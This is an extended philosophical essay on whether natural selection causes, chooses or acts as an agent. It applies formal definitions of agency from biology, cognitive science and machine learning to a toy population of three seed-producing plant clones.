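This does not make a population of colonies an agent. Swarms in the same wood compete for the same hollow trees, and nothing counts the colonies or acts on the count. If colonies with careful scouts survive more winters, they become more common in the same way odour-learners do.

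## Natural selection as a whole: whether it causes and whether it chooses

Biologists say that selection favours bee colonies with careful scouts, which makes selection sound like something that acts on them. Darwin's critics complained that he wrote about natural selection as "an active power or Deity". He replied that nobody objects when an author says that gravity rules the movements of the planets. LitCharts' *The Origin of Species* quotes this passage, in which he also says that such metaphors are almost necessary for brevity, and that by "Nature" he means only the combined action and product of natural laws. Elsewhere in the *Origin* (Darwin Online), he notes that nobody now objects to working out the effects of gravity, though Leibniz once accused Newton of bringing miracles into philosophy.

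The comparison with gravity supports the metaphor's suggestion that selection causes change, but not that it chooses. Gravity makes planets move without choosing their orbits, and selection might likewise change populations without choosing anything. It might not even be a cause, if "selection" is only a name for the overall result of many births and deaths.

### A toy that sorts balls

The philosopher Elliott Sober uses a toy that belonged to his young son to explain what it means to select for something. *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) reproduces his description. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of discs, with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. When a child shakes the toy, each ball falls until it meets holes too small for it, so the smallest balls end up at the bottom.

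Suppose all the smallest balls are green and none of the others are. After a good shake, every ball at the bottom is green. Sober calls this selection of green balls but selection for smallness, because size determined how far each ball fell. We can check this by adding a small red ball, which will reach the bottom, and a large green one, which will not.

Biologists face the same problem when one gene affects several traits. *From Toys to Games* points out that linked traits can spread together even if only one of them helps organisms survive and reproduce. In the wasp experiment, for example, wasps were selected for learning about colours near hosts, but their descendants also learned better about other cues.

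The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that selection could distinguish between traits that always occur together. A person can want small balls without caring whether they are green, but selection has no mind and can't want one trait rather than the other. Sober quotes him as suggesting that what the toy sorts for depends on a "very local law". But a local fact about the toy's holes seems to be enough. Even if a child shakes the toy because she wants green balls, it sorts them by size, because the holes stop any ball that is too big. We can therefore say which trait is selected for without saying that anyone wants it.

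The toy's discs are separate from its balls, which is misleading because nothing in the wild corresponds to the discs. One fly eats bad food, another meets a spider, and a third never finds a mate. Selection is not a further event that happens to them, so it is unclear what it could add to the causes of their deaths.

### Whether selection is a cause

Walsh, Lewens and Ariew (2002), in *The Trials of Life*, argue that selection is not a force. Suppose that half of a thousand flies are odour-learners, and that their higher fitness leads us to expect 55 percent in the next generation, but we count 57 percent. Biologists would usually attribute five points of this seven-point increase to selection and two to drift. On their view, this division does not describe two forces pushing the population in the same direction.

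The engine and the current are separate, however, and either could move the boat alone, whereas the five points and the two points come from the same births and deaths. Drift did not cause any fly's death. Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017), in *Four Pillars of Statisticalism*, say that selection and drift belong to a statistical description of how a population changes and are not "discrete, apportionable causes".

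On this view, selection can still explain things. If a thousand people each toss a coin, we can explain why about half get heads without supposing that anything pushes the total towards 500. Each toss has physical causes, but the explanation leaves them out. Walsh and his colleagues, whom philosophers call statisticalists, think explanations by selection work in much the same way.

Millstein argues that selection is a population-level causal process, not a statistical summary or something that happens to organisms one at a time. Several philosophers on her side of the debate appeal to interventions. Just as we test whether a switch controls a light by flipping it, we can test selection by changing which types reproduce more and seeing whether the population evolves differently. Dunlap and Stephens did this by making odours reliable for some fly populations and colours reliable for others.

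A statisticalist can answer that Dunlap and Stephens changed the conditions each fly faced. On this view, reliable odours affected the flies individually, and selection caused nothing beyond those effects. But this answer leaves out the comparison between types. Odour-learners averaging 2.2 offspring spread because colour-learners average only 1.8. If the colour-learners' average rose to 2.2, the odour-learners would stop spreading, even though nothing about them had changed. The difference between the types is a property of the population, not of any one fly.

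How convincing this is depends on whether the types compete. If food and space are unlimited, a change in each type's share of the population may be mere arithmetic, as when a girl becomes the shorter of two sisters because the other one has grown. If the vial holds only a thousand flies, the extra offspring of one type take places that offspring of the other type would have had. The difference in reproduction then affects what happens to individual flies, so it is more natural to call that difference a cause.

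Populations divided into groups are a problem for the causal view. In the earlier example of cells in generous and mean groups, cheats gained on cooperators within each kind of group, but cooperators gained in the population as a whole. Whether selection favours cooperators therefore seems to depend on whether we divide the population into groups, and a cause should not depend on that choice. Millstein's side can reply that cheats outdid their neighbours and that groups with more cooperators grew faster. Both are true however we describe the cells, and the one we report depends on the question we are asking.

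Lawrence Shapiro and Sober accuse the statisticalists of making selection an epiphenomenon, something with causes but no effects. They think it is a mistake to ask whether selection would make a difference if everything about the individual organisms stayed the same, because selection cannot change unless something about the organisms or their surroundings does. By that standard, an oven's heat would not cook anything either, since the heat cannot change while every molecule moves exactly as before. *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Epiphenomenalism* replies that the statistical view need not treat selection as an epiphenomenon.

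Other positions fall in between. Bourrat, in *Evolution is About Populations, But Its Causes are About Individuals*, holds that populations are what evolve, but that the causes of their evolution concern individuals. Stuart Glennan similarly argues that processes in individual organisms produce selection.

Both sides would predict the same shares in the next generation, so we cannot settle the dispute by counting flies. In Carroll's podcast interview *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, Okasha describes a similar difficulty in the debate over whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. He says it was not always obvious whether the two sides disagreed about the facts or had chosen different ways of describing them.

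The dispute over whether selection is a cause matters less for agency than one might expect. Selection cannot act if it is only a statistical pattern, and being a cause would not be enough to make it an agent, since frost and gravity are causes too. Even a minimal agent has to contain the immediate cause of what it does, but selection among flies depends as much on spiders and the weather as on the flies.

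### Whether selection aims at fitness

Most talk of strategies in biology is what Okasha calls type 1 agential thinking, which treats an evolved thing, such as a cactus, as the agent. Type 2 treats the process of selection as the agent, often called Mother Nature, who keeps the best variants and discards the rest. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees with Okasha that type 2 is probably more harmful than useful. He adds that Darwin was uneasy about talking this way, but that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended type 2.

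Okasha's main complaint about the image of Mother Nature, as Veit (2021) explains in *Agential thinking*, is that it encourages the common mistake of thinking that selection always leads to higher fitness and ends in perfectly adapted organisms, rather than that selection lacks beliefs and desires. If there were a theorem that selection maximises fitness, we could at least say what Mother Nature was trying to do. According to Wilson, Okasha examines several attempts to justify this claim, including Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" and Grafen's more recent work, and concludes that no theory justifies it in general. It holds in some models, but only under restrictive assumptions.

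A simple version of Fisher's theorem shows the problem. In an asexual population with fixed fitnesses, selection raises mean fitness each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. Suppose half the flies are odour-learners, which have 2.2 offspring each, and the other half have 1.8. The mean is 2 and every fly is 0.2 away from it, so the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.04. Mean fitness should therefore rise by 0.02. In the next generation, odour-learners make up 55 percent of the flies and the mean is 2.02, as expected.

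Suppose that organisms play the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, with payoffs as fitnesses, and that 90 percent of them cooperate. Cooperators average 2.7, defectors average 4.6, and the mean fitness of the population is 2.89. In the next generation, the share of defectors rises from 10 to about 16 percent. If each type's fitness had stayed the same, this would have raised mean fitness by 0.11, which is the part of the change that Fisher's theorem correctly describes. But everyone now meets more defectors, so the fitness of both types falls and the population's mean fitness drops to about 2.82.

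Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, replies that Okasha expects the wrong thing from the theorem, which identifies the agent and its goal rather than predicting perfect adaptation. In Gardner's account, the agent is the individual organism, and its goal is to maximise its own fitness. When relatives interact, the goal becomes inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction. A social group can be an agent too, but only if there is little or no selection within it.

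Gardner also defends agents as useful fictions. Biologists who study rabbit numbers often treat population size as a complex number because this helps with the calculations, even though no real population has a complex size. He thinks agents help biologists in a similar way, because people are good at working out what someone with a goal should do. According to Veit, Okasha answered that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher.

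Whoever is right about Fisher, Gardner treats organisms and sometimes groups as agents, but not selection itself. His view fits the Prisoner's Dilemma well, since each defector does better than the cooperators around it while mean fitness falls. If selection were the agent, it would be hard to say whether that fall was a success or a failure.

### A cycle that fits no ranking

Economists can treat a chooser as maximising something only if its choices fit a consistent ranking, and selection does not always meet this condition. For example, biologists have found three strains of *Escherichia coli* that differ in how they handle a toxin. Poisoners release it, immune cells can survive it, and sensitive cells cannot. Making the toxin slows growth a lot, and immunity slows it a little.

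The table shows how many surviving daughters a cell has on average when a large group of newcomers arrives in a population of another strain. The numbers are invented.

| Residents | Newcomers | Daughters per resident | Daughters per newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| sensitive | poisoners | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| poisoners | immune | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| immune | sensitive | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The newcomers win each time, so after three replacements the population is sensitive again. If these replacements were choices, selection would prefer poisoners to sensitive cells, immune cells to poisoners, and sensitive cells to immune ones. As in rock-paper-scissors, we cannot rank the three strains from best to worst. The average number of daughters falls from 2.0 to 1.6 when the poisoners take over, then rises to 1.8 with the immune cells and back to 2.0 with the sensitive ones.

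A defender of Mother Nature could describe her options by number of daughters instead of by strain. Her choices are then consistent, because she always picks the cells that have more daughters in the current population (1.6 over 1.2, 1.8 over 1.6, and 2.0 over 1.8). But cells that have more daughters become more common by definition, so saying that selection prefers them doesn't tell us which strain will spread. To find that out, we still have to work out the effects of the poison.

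Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe another way a ranking can fail. A complete ranking has to cover every pair of options, but evolution produces many pairs that cannot be ranked. Grass and grasshoppers, for example, live in such different ways that neither is better than the other, and the success of one does not exclude the other. This differs from the case of the bacteria, where selection seems to rank every pair, but in a circle.

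### Darwinian paranoia

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith warns that once people start thinking about evolution in terms of agents, they find it hard to stop. He borrows the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" from Richard Francis for the habit of explaining every evolutionary outcome by "reasons, plots, and strategies". Veit supports this with evidence from psychology. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animation of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and viewers described the shapes as having intentions. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano gives talks with an orangutan puppet, and audiences cannot help feeling that it is aware of them.

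Dennett thinks the habit is mostly a strength. In what he calls the intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. If these predictions succeed, he sees no need for a sharp line between real agents and things that merely behave like them. He applies the stance to evolution itself. He also complains that Godfrey-Smith's book contains none of the embarrassing examples one would expect, in which talk of agents misled biologists.

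Veit tries to supply some. He defines agential thinking as modelling something as making a choice to achieve a goal, and his main example comes from Paul Rainey's work on bacteria. Some mutants of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface of their broth, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then appear that live in the mat without making glue, and the mat collapses as they multiply. Biologists called these cells cheats, but Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that because the cheats can leave a doomed mat, they could help it reproduce, much as seeds do for a plant. In a later experiment, groups whose life cycle included cheats became fitter than groups that had to get rid of them.

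Another example is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells join to make spores when starving. One cheating strain could not make viable spores without help from others, but it eventually gave rise to a new type that could make them on its own and outcompeted other strains. The biologist Corina Tarnita recommends calling such cells "non-producers" instead of cheats, so that researchers stay open to the idea that they have a useful role.

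These cases are good evidence that a loaded word can discourage biologists from considering a hypothesis, but weaker evidence against thinking in terms of agents in general. Veit asks whether the mistake was thinking of the cells as agents or only as cheats. Someone who called them colonists would also have been treating them as agents, but might have thought of Rainey's hypothesis sooner. The examples concern type 1, since the supposed cheats are cells, so they are not evidence of how often talk of Mother Nature misleads biologists.

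Godfrey-Smith has another objection that applies more directly to evolution as a whole. An agent that pursues a long-term goal must last, if only as copies, until it succeeds or fails. But evolution can continue without anything that persists throughout, as a series of new organisms that resemble earlier ones in some ways and differ in others. If we insist on finding an agent, we may therefore imagine a lasting thing that the process does not need, such as an immortal gene or a species with a plan.

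### Nature as a designer

Some economists use Nature as a character in their models without claiming that it is an agent. They start from the relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it but is not fully under the principal's control. For example, a shop owner who cannot watch an assistant all day might offer a commission on sales. Arthur Robson, and Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, put Nature in the owner's place and the organism in the assistant's. In their models, Nature "wants" offspring and influences the organism through what it enjoys and expects.

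Robson asks why Nature would give organisms preferences instead of fixed instructions. He answers that an organism that values certain outcomes, and can learn how to get them, can cope with situations its ancestors never met. Samuelson and Swinkels ask why people have tastes that do not seem to serve reproduction directly. They argue that if an organism does not fully understand how its actions lead to offspring, giving it a taste for things that usually contribute, such as food, can help it reproduce.

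Suppose an animal can eat extra food before winter. The added risk from predators reduces its offspring by one on average, but the fat brings it three more if the winter is hard. Half of all winters are hard, so eating gains it 0.5 offspring on average. An animal that starts with a 20 percent expectation of a hard winter would calculate a loss of 0.4 offspring and not eat the extra food. Natural selection could correct this by raising the animal's expectation to 50 percent, or by leaving the expectation alone and adding a pleasure in eating that the animal values as much as two thirds of an offspring.

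The animal with the false expectation would then eat too, and it would also respond correctly to evidence. If both animals see a sign that is four times more likely before a mild winter, the accurate one expects a hard winter with probability 0.2 and the other with probability about 0.06, and both stop eating. With a pleasure of exactly this size, both animals make the same choice whatever the evidence about the winter. The false prior is therefore as good for reproduction as the true one, and selection favors neither. This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat inherited priors as evolution's beliefs.

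Economists who use this device calculate what a well-informed designer would do as a shortcut for predicting where selection will end up. They do not claim that anything in nature compares designs. The shortcut works only when selection leads to the best design. In the earlier market with two firms, selection spread a false model that lowered every firm's profit. A designer trying to maximize the firms' profits would have avoided that model.

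### Whether selection can look ahead

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* helps explain how natural selection can produce animals prepared for next winter without the forecast a designer would need. A selection process tries many options, evaluates each one, and then tries more. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, can follow only one path, and each move affects what it can do next. If the missile turns the wrong way, it cannot go back and try the other turn. Demski classes natural selection as a selection process because it tests genes by whether the organisms carrying them survive. It does not need to predict which variants will succeed, since most of them can fail.

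A chess program combines the two. It plays each game only once, but before every move it searches through many possible continuations. This is close to what we mean by foresight, because the program can reject bad moves before playing them. Natural selection has no model of the world in which to test variants, so seeds that do not suit the weather are eliminated only when they actually die.

Demski says that the distinction between selection and control is blurry and that he is still somewhat confused about it. In his clearest examples of selection, only the final result matters, and trying one option does not change how good the others are. Evolution meets neither condition very well. Every trial is a life that affects other organisms, and whether the sensitive bacteria do well depends on which strain took over before them. Natural selection therefore resembles a controller in that it cannot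 go back, but this does not show that it can plan.

Chance can make selection look far-sighted by spreading a mutation before it becomes useful. Suppose a mutation gives its bearers 0.1 percent fewer offspring in ordinary times but protects them from a drought that comes every few hundred generations. In the Wright-Fisher model, a single mutant has practically no chance of taking over a population of 10,000 in ordinary times. In a population of 100, luck matters more than such a small disadvantage, so the mutant's descendants have a 0.9 percent chance of taking over, compared with 1 percent for a mutation that has no effect on offspring number.

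If thousands of small populations live on separate islands, the mutation will take over a few of them by luck. When the drought comes, only those populations survive, and their descendants can settle the empty islands. An observer who arrived afterwards might think that selection had accepted a small loss for generations in order to prepare. Over many droughts, lineages that cannot easily lose the protection will also outlast those that can, so it may become hard to reverse.

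But a useless mutation that lowered fitness by the same amount would have taken over just as many islands before the first drought. If selection had foresight, the two mutations would have fared differently from the start. After many droughts, the surviving lineages are well prepared for another because of what happened to their ancestors, but they may be completely unprepared for a flood.

### Whether evolution can be the source of agency

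Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution, whether or not it is itself an agent, cannot be the ultimate source of organisms' agency. They begin with artificial systems that learn from rewards. An engineer decides what counts as a reward, so the system's goals come from the engineer. Animals seem to have goals of their own, because hunger and thirst help keep their bodies within the limits they need to survive. The usual explanation for those limits is evolution. But evolution cannot begin until there are things that maintain and copy themselves, so it cannot explain how there first came to be anything that could succeed or fail at surviving.

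Hamidi and Deacon look for the answer in thermodynamics. A candle flame keeps its shape only by using up the wax it depends on. They contrast the flame with an "autogen", a hypothetical system much simpler than a cell, in which a group of molecules speed up one another's production and also produce the material for a container. The container keeps the molecules together, and if it breaks, they can rebuild it. Hamidi and Deacon think such a system would be a minimal agent because it would preserve the conditions for its own existence. They do not claim that this is enough to explain human agency.

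Selection does need something to work on, but it can still explain most of what particular agents want. For example, it can explain why flies avoid quinine and not sugar, even if it cannot explain how anything that a poison could harm first came to exist.

The argument is a stronger objection to the idea that selection is itself an agent. Hamidi and Deacon mostly assume that evolution has no purposes, but their account of the autogen suggests a reason to agree. An autogen rebuilds its container, and a fly leaves bad food. Selection has nothing comparable to protect. If all the flies in a vial became equally fit, selection would stop, and nothing in the vial would try to restart it.

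## Formal definitions of agency applied to one evolving population

Selection has nothing to protect, but some definitions of an agent don't require the agent to protect anything. Several definitions from artificial life, cognitive science and machine learning are precise enough to apply step by step to a single case. The three clones of annual plants, which make 20, 50 and 80 percent A-seeds, are a good test case because we know everything about how they behave.

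When the population is treated as a system, its input is the year's weather, its state is each clone's share of the population, and its output is the mix of seeds in the next crop. Only Friston and Campbell developed their account for evolution. The other definitions come from people thinking mainly about robots, cells and software, so every verdict on the clones comes from applying a definition, not from results its proposers published.

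### A decision problem that the clones solve

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) consider a machine with an internal state, an input that changes the state and an output that depends only on the state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a problem in which someone has to act without seeing the true state of the world. It specifies the hidden states, how they change, the signals they produce, the available actions and the reward each action brings.

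The machine and the problem together count as an agent if we can translate the machine's internal states into beliefs about the hidden state that meet two conditions. The beliefs must change by Bayes' rule with every input, and the machine must always output the action with the highest expected total reward given those beliefs. In Biehl and Virgo's example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. If we read the number as the probability of the first hidden state, this is the best policy for a known problem with two hidden states.

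A suitable problem for the clones, with long-run growth as the goal, has these parts:

| Part of the problem | In the plant example |
|---|---|
| Hidden state, h | the long-run proportion of A years, which is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and never changes |
| Signal | whether the year is A or B |
| Action, a | the proportion of A-seeds in the crop |
| Reward | the expected logarithm of growth, h ln(4a) + (1 − h) ln(4(1 − a)) |
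| Belief | each clone's share, read as the probability that h equals its A-fraction |

The shares change by Bayes' rule, as before. The crop does not affect the weather, so the best plan is to maximise each year's expected reward separately. If p is the probability of an A year given the beliefs, and a is the fraction of A-seeds in the crop, the expected reward is p ln(4a) + (1 − p) ln(4(1 − a)), which is highest when a = p. The population's fraction of A-seeds always equals p, because both are the same weighted average of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. For example, after A, A and B, its crop of 60 percent A-seeds has an expected reward of 0.71, compared with 0.69 for an even mix and 0.61 for 80 percent A-seeds.

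The population therefore passes, and it would still pass if half of the mismatched seeds survived. Its crop after A, A and B would then differ from the forecast that matches its shares, as before, but the best crop for someone with a forecast of p would be 3p − 1. For the forecast of 51.3 percent, that is 53.9 percent, which is the population's crop.

The verdict depends more on the choice of goal. If the goal is to have as many surviving seeds as possible next year, a forecast of 60 percent calls for only A-seeds, and the population is producing the wrong crop. Other goals besides growth also fit. If the reward were minus the squared difference between a and h, the best crop would again be p, so we could equally describe the population as trying to guess the proportion of A years and indifferent to growth. The population never registers its growth rate, but this doesn't help us choose between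 the two descriptions, because Biehl and Virgo do not require a machine to observe its rewards.

Random drift would also prevent any real population from meeting Biehl and Virgo's definition if its shares are interpreted as its beliefs, because the definition requires exact updating. Biehl and Virgo leave approximations for later work. Mutation need not be an obstacle, because the hidden state in a POMDP can change from time to time.

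The beliefs must be consistent but can be wrong. If 60 percent of years are A years, none of the three hypotheses is true, and the population ends up practically certain that the figure is 50 percent. Biehl and Virgo would call this consistent reasoning from a wrong model. In one sense, then, a population could be mistaken, but only relative to an interpretation that an observer has chosen.

### Beliefs and goals attributed together

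McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, try to make Dennett's intentional stance mathematical. They consider only what an observer could see from outside a system, whereas Biehl and Virgo look at its internal workings. They describe a system by how its outputs would depend on every possible sequence of inputs, and ask whether this behaviour would be the best possible in some imaginary environment. This environment includes a success signal, which the system need not receive, and the goal is for success to happen at least once. If no other behaviour would have a higher chance of achieving this, an observer may treat the system as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted that success.

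McGregor and colleagues call the imaginary environment a teleo-environment, and they do not try to separate the belief in it from the desire. The clones show why separating them is hard, because growers with different beliefs and desires can plant the same crop, and nobody could tell them apart from the crop alone. A crop of 60 percent A-seeds is right for a grower who thinks that 60 percent of years are A years and values only seeds that match the weather. It is also right for one who thinks that 53 percent are A years and values a mismatched seed half as much as a matching one.

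Their approach leads to an unusual form of updating called value-laden filtering. Suppose we say that the population's goal is to establish a seedling on a nearby island at least once. Each year the wind carries one of the population's seeds there. There is a 90 percent probability that the island has entered a wet spell, in which case a seedling took hold last year and only an A-seed could take hold this year. Otherwise the island is in a dry spell, last year's seed died, and only a B-seed could take hold this year. Nothing on the mainland shows which has happened.

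An ordinary forecaster would bet on the wet spell and send an A-seed. But that seed would grow only if a seedling was already growing on the island, so the chance of at least one success would stay at 90 percent. Sending a B-seed raises it to 100 percent. The best policy is therefore to act as if the first attempt had failed, although it probably succeeded. Value-laden filtering is Bayesian updating on both the observations and the assumption that success has not happened yet.

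The clones' shares change with the weather alone, without any such assumption, but this does not disqualify them. For every attribution that fits a system's behaviour, McGregor and colleagues construct another that has at most one success, gives every policy the same chance of succeeding, and allows ordinary Bayesian updating.

The population passes this test too, if we round its crops to whole percentages so that there are finitely many outputs, as required. But every system passes, because every system has at least one attribution that fits. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that a system's behaviour is the only best one for some teleo-environment if and only if the system is deterministic. The very large population is deterministic, since the same sequence of years always leads to the same crop. In one suitable teleo-environment,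 success requires 50 percent A-seeds in the first year, 62 percent after an A year and so on, and any other crop makes success permanently impossible. If chance affected which seeds found room to grow, the population's behaviour would no longer be the only best one for any teleo-environment, but some attributions would still permit it.

### Whether the population would adapt if its seeds fared differently

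Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test that is harder to pass by accident. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly stops the flow, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under this definition. In their main example, a mouse on slippery ice can go left or right, and the cheese is usually on the right. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it goes left.

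The change has to last long enough for the system to respond. Moving the cheese once without warning is not a useful test, because even a clever mouse would go the wrong way. Nor, in the plant example, is a single unusual year in which mismatched seeds survived. A lasting improvement in the soil, after which half of the mismatched seeds always survived, would be a proper test.

The population responds to such an improvement. If 60 percent of years are A years, the 0.8 clone eventually takes over instead of the 0.5 clone, which is consistent with the rise in the best A-fraction from 0.6 to 0.8. Kenton and colleagues also require that the response disappear if the outputs make no difference. The population meets this requirement too, because if every seed survived whatever its type, all three clones would grow equally fast and their shares would not change.

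A researcher could still miss the response by choosing the wrong change. Suppose A-seeds and B-seeds swapped roles, so that each survived only in the years that used to kill it. The 0.5 clone would win both before and after the swap, so anyone who compared only the final crops would see no difference. Kenton and colleagues' procedure avoids this error by trying many interventions and looking for any that has an effect.

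A single clone fails the test, because the 0.2 clone makes 20 percent A-seeds in any soil. Kenton and colleagues say an installed thermostat fails too, because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if the heater had started cooling the room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known, so the thermostat passes if we count the design process as part of the system. A program that has finished learning from rewards also usually fails, while the training process that produced it passes. The clones resemble finished programs, and the population together with selection resembles the training. So whether the population passes depends on whether we count selection as part of the system.

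The test does not distinguish adapting in advance from adapting after failures, since the mouse may learn by going the wrong way many times. A grower who had seen A, A and B and heard about the better soil would switch from 60 to 80 percent A-seeds at once, but the population's first crop in the new soil would still be 60 percent A-seeds. In a typical sequence of years, the 0.8 clone would then need about 145 years to reach 95 percent of the population, and it would do so only because more of the other clones' seeds had died.

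López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) make this difference part of their definition in *A Matter of Time*. They reserve "agency" for systems that adjust how they interact with their surroundings in light of possible futures, and use weaker terms for systems that only maintain themselves. The clones would not be an agent in this sense. A clone that had inherited a response to moist soil could make the right seeds before any died, but then each plant would be anticipating the conditions, rather than the population.

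### Boundaries, sources of action and norms

*Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, defines agency by how a system is organised. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own activity and follow norms of its own. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. A person with Parkinson's tremors is the source of the movements, but the movements follow no norm. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warming satisfies a norm of the kitten's own, its need to stay warm, but the mother is the one acting.

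The first condition requires a system to be a network of processes that depend on one another, so that each would run down if isolated from the rest. A plant's roots and leaves depend on each other in this way. The three clones don't meet the condition as a group, because removing two of them would leave the third growing as before. Making seeds and germinating do depend on each other, but each clone completes this cycle on its own, so applying the condition to these processes would give us three individuals instead of one.

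The second condition does not require a system to supply the energy for everything it does. Someone who dives off a cliff moves in almost the same way as someone who falls off it, and gravity supplies most of the energy in both cases. Only the diver acts, because she changed her situation by jumping. The plants make their own seeds, but the weather changes the mix from one crop to the next by killing some of the plants. In this respect the population is more like the kitten than the bacterium.

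The population does a little better on norms. Barandiaran and colleagues count a change as adaptive if it helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the system, and a crop that suits the weather helps the plants to persist. On balance, the population still fails the definition, mainly because it is not an individual in the required sense. Barandiaran and colleagues allow agency at other scales and do not restrict it to living things, so the population does not fail merely for being a group. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) again bases agency on self-maintaining organisation, from protocells to human beings.

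Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, draw a different lesson from these conditions. They divide them into four by separating having a goal from adapting in pursuit of it, and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on a frame of reference, a set of prior choices that they regard as arbitrary. For the clones, two sets of choices lead to opposite verdicts:

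| Condition | Choice under which the population qualifies | Choice under which it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | all the plants in the field | only processes that need one another |
| Source of action | describe only the weather, the shares and the crop, so that the shares determine the crop | also describe the death of each seed, so that the weather changes the shares |
| Goal | anything that the crops would maximise, given some beliefs | only a norm whose violation the population itself corrects |
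| Adaptation | any change in the crop in response to the weather | only a change in the rule that links past weather to crops |

By the standard in the fourth row, the population never adapts, because anyone who knows the starting shares can write down one fixed rule that gives the crop after every possible sequence of years. The same is true of any other system whose responses follow a fixed rule.

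Barandiaran and colleagues would disagree that boundaries are arbitrary. They argue that an agent must draw its own boundary. If an observer had to draw it, that observer would already have to be an agent, so another observer would have to draw its boundary, and so on forever. Abel and colleagues cite Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity.

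Both seem partly right. We choose whether to require that parts depend on one another, but it is a fact about the plants that any two clones can disappear without harming the third. Every observer who removed them would get the same result. A frame is also easier to defend when it suits the question. A frame in which any pattern of crops would count as pursuing a goal is little help if we want to know whether the population has a goal of its own. Abel and colleagues do not claim that all frames are equally useful, and they leave principles for choosing between them to further research.

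### One process of inference at two speeds

Friston and Campbell describe both the plants and the population as making inferences. The plants do so quickly, using inherited models, while the population does so slowly, as selection compares those models. At both speeds, the measure of success is how probable a model makes the evidence. A bacterium from a hot spring does badly in a cool pond because its genes in effect encode a model in which heat is probable.

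The slow half of this account fits the clones exactly. If a clone's A-fraction is treated as the probability it assigns to an A year, its share of the population grows according to the probability it assigned to the years that occurred. The fast half barely applies, because a seed's type is fixed before the weather arrives and the plants in the example never respond to anything. If seeds could wait in the soil until it was wet enough, each would have something to infer, and selection would favour models that led to good decisions about waiting.

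This account applies to the population as one thing only if a layer of sensory and active states separates its internal states from the outside world, so that the outside world can affect the internal states only through this layer. We could take the clones' shares as the internal states, the crop as the active state and the survival of the seeds as the sensory state. The weather then affects the shares only through survival, as the account requires. But the surviving seeds are next year's plants, so the sensory and internal states are two descriptions of the same organisms. A bacterium's receptors, by contrast, are distinct from the chemistry inside it.

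Friston and Campbell also report the unexpected result that their method cannot describe a population of one species by itself, because it needs several kinds of thing that influence one another. Three clones in an unlimited field do not influence each other, so we would have to add something, perhaps competition for space or an animal that eats the seeds, before the population qualified as a learner. Even then, the account gives the population no clear actions, because the organisms act and the slow process only revises what they start with. Friston and Campbell say only that organisms behave as if they held beliefs, and that both processes appear to maximise the same quantity.

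### When too many systems pass

Almost everything meets Biehl and Virgo's definition, so we learn little about a system by showing that it does. The 0.2 clone on its own meets it as an agent that is certain that 20 percent of years are A years and makes the best crop for that belief. Evidence never changes the belief, which is consistent with Bayes' rule because the rule never changes a probability of 1. Even the drying puddles, whose shares of the remaining water happened to follow Bayes' rule, meet the definition if we give them a goal that every possible output serves equally well.

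Abel and colleagues point out that such an empty goal always exists, since any behaviour is optimal when all rewards are zero. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. López-Díaz and Gershenson raise a similar objection to definitions based on stability and to theories like Friston's. Flames and hurricanes also keep a recognisable form, and pendulums and power grids also have the kind of steady state those theories describe.

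The four tests that give a definite answer sort the plants and the puddles as follows:

| System | Its behaviour solves some decision problem, given consistent beliefs | Its behaviour is the best for some imaginary environment | It adapts if its outputs have different effects | It maintains itself and regulates its own activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-clone population | yes | yes | yes, if selection is part of the system | no |
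| The 0.2 clone alone | yes | yes | no | no |
| Drying puddles | yes, with an empty goal | yes | no | no |

One reply to the objection is that the permissive definitions are not meant to identify real agents. McGregor and colleagues ask which attributions of belief and desire are consistent with a system's behaviour, and they leave it to the observer whether to make one. They admit that their framework does not yet provide a way to tell which attributions are better than others. They doubt that it would ever help to explain an agent by saying it believes that doing anything other than what it does would mean failure.

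They suspect the answer lies in the limits on what a system can do. In a simple version of a well-known puzzle, a driver must leave the road at the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns off or never does, she fails. If she tosses a coin at each exit, she succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best anyone can do without memory. Her behaviour looks senseless until we know both her goal and her limitation. An attribution that specifies a limitation can also be wrong about more things, which makes it more informative.

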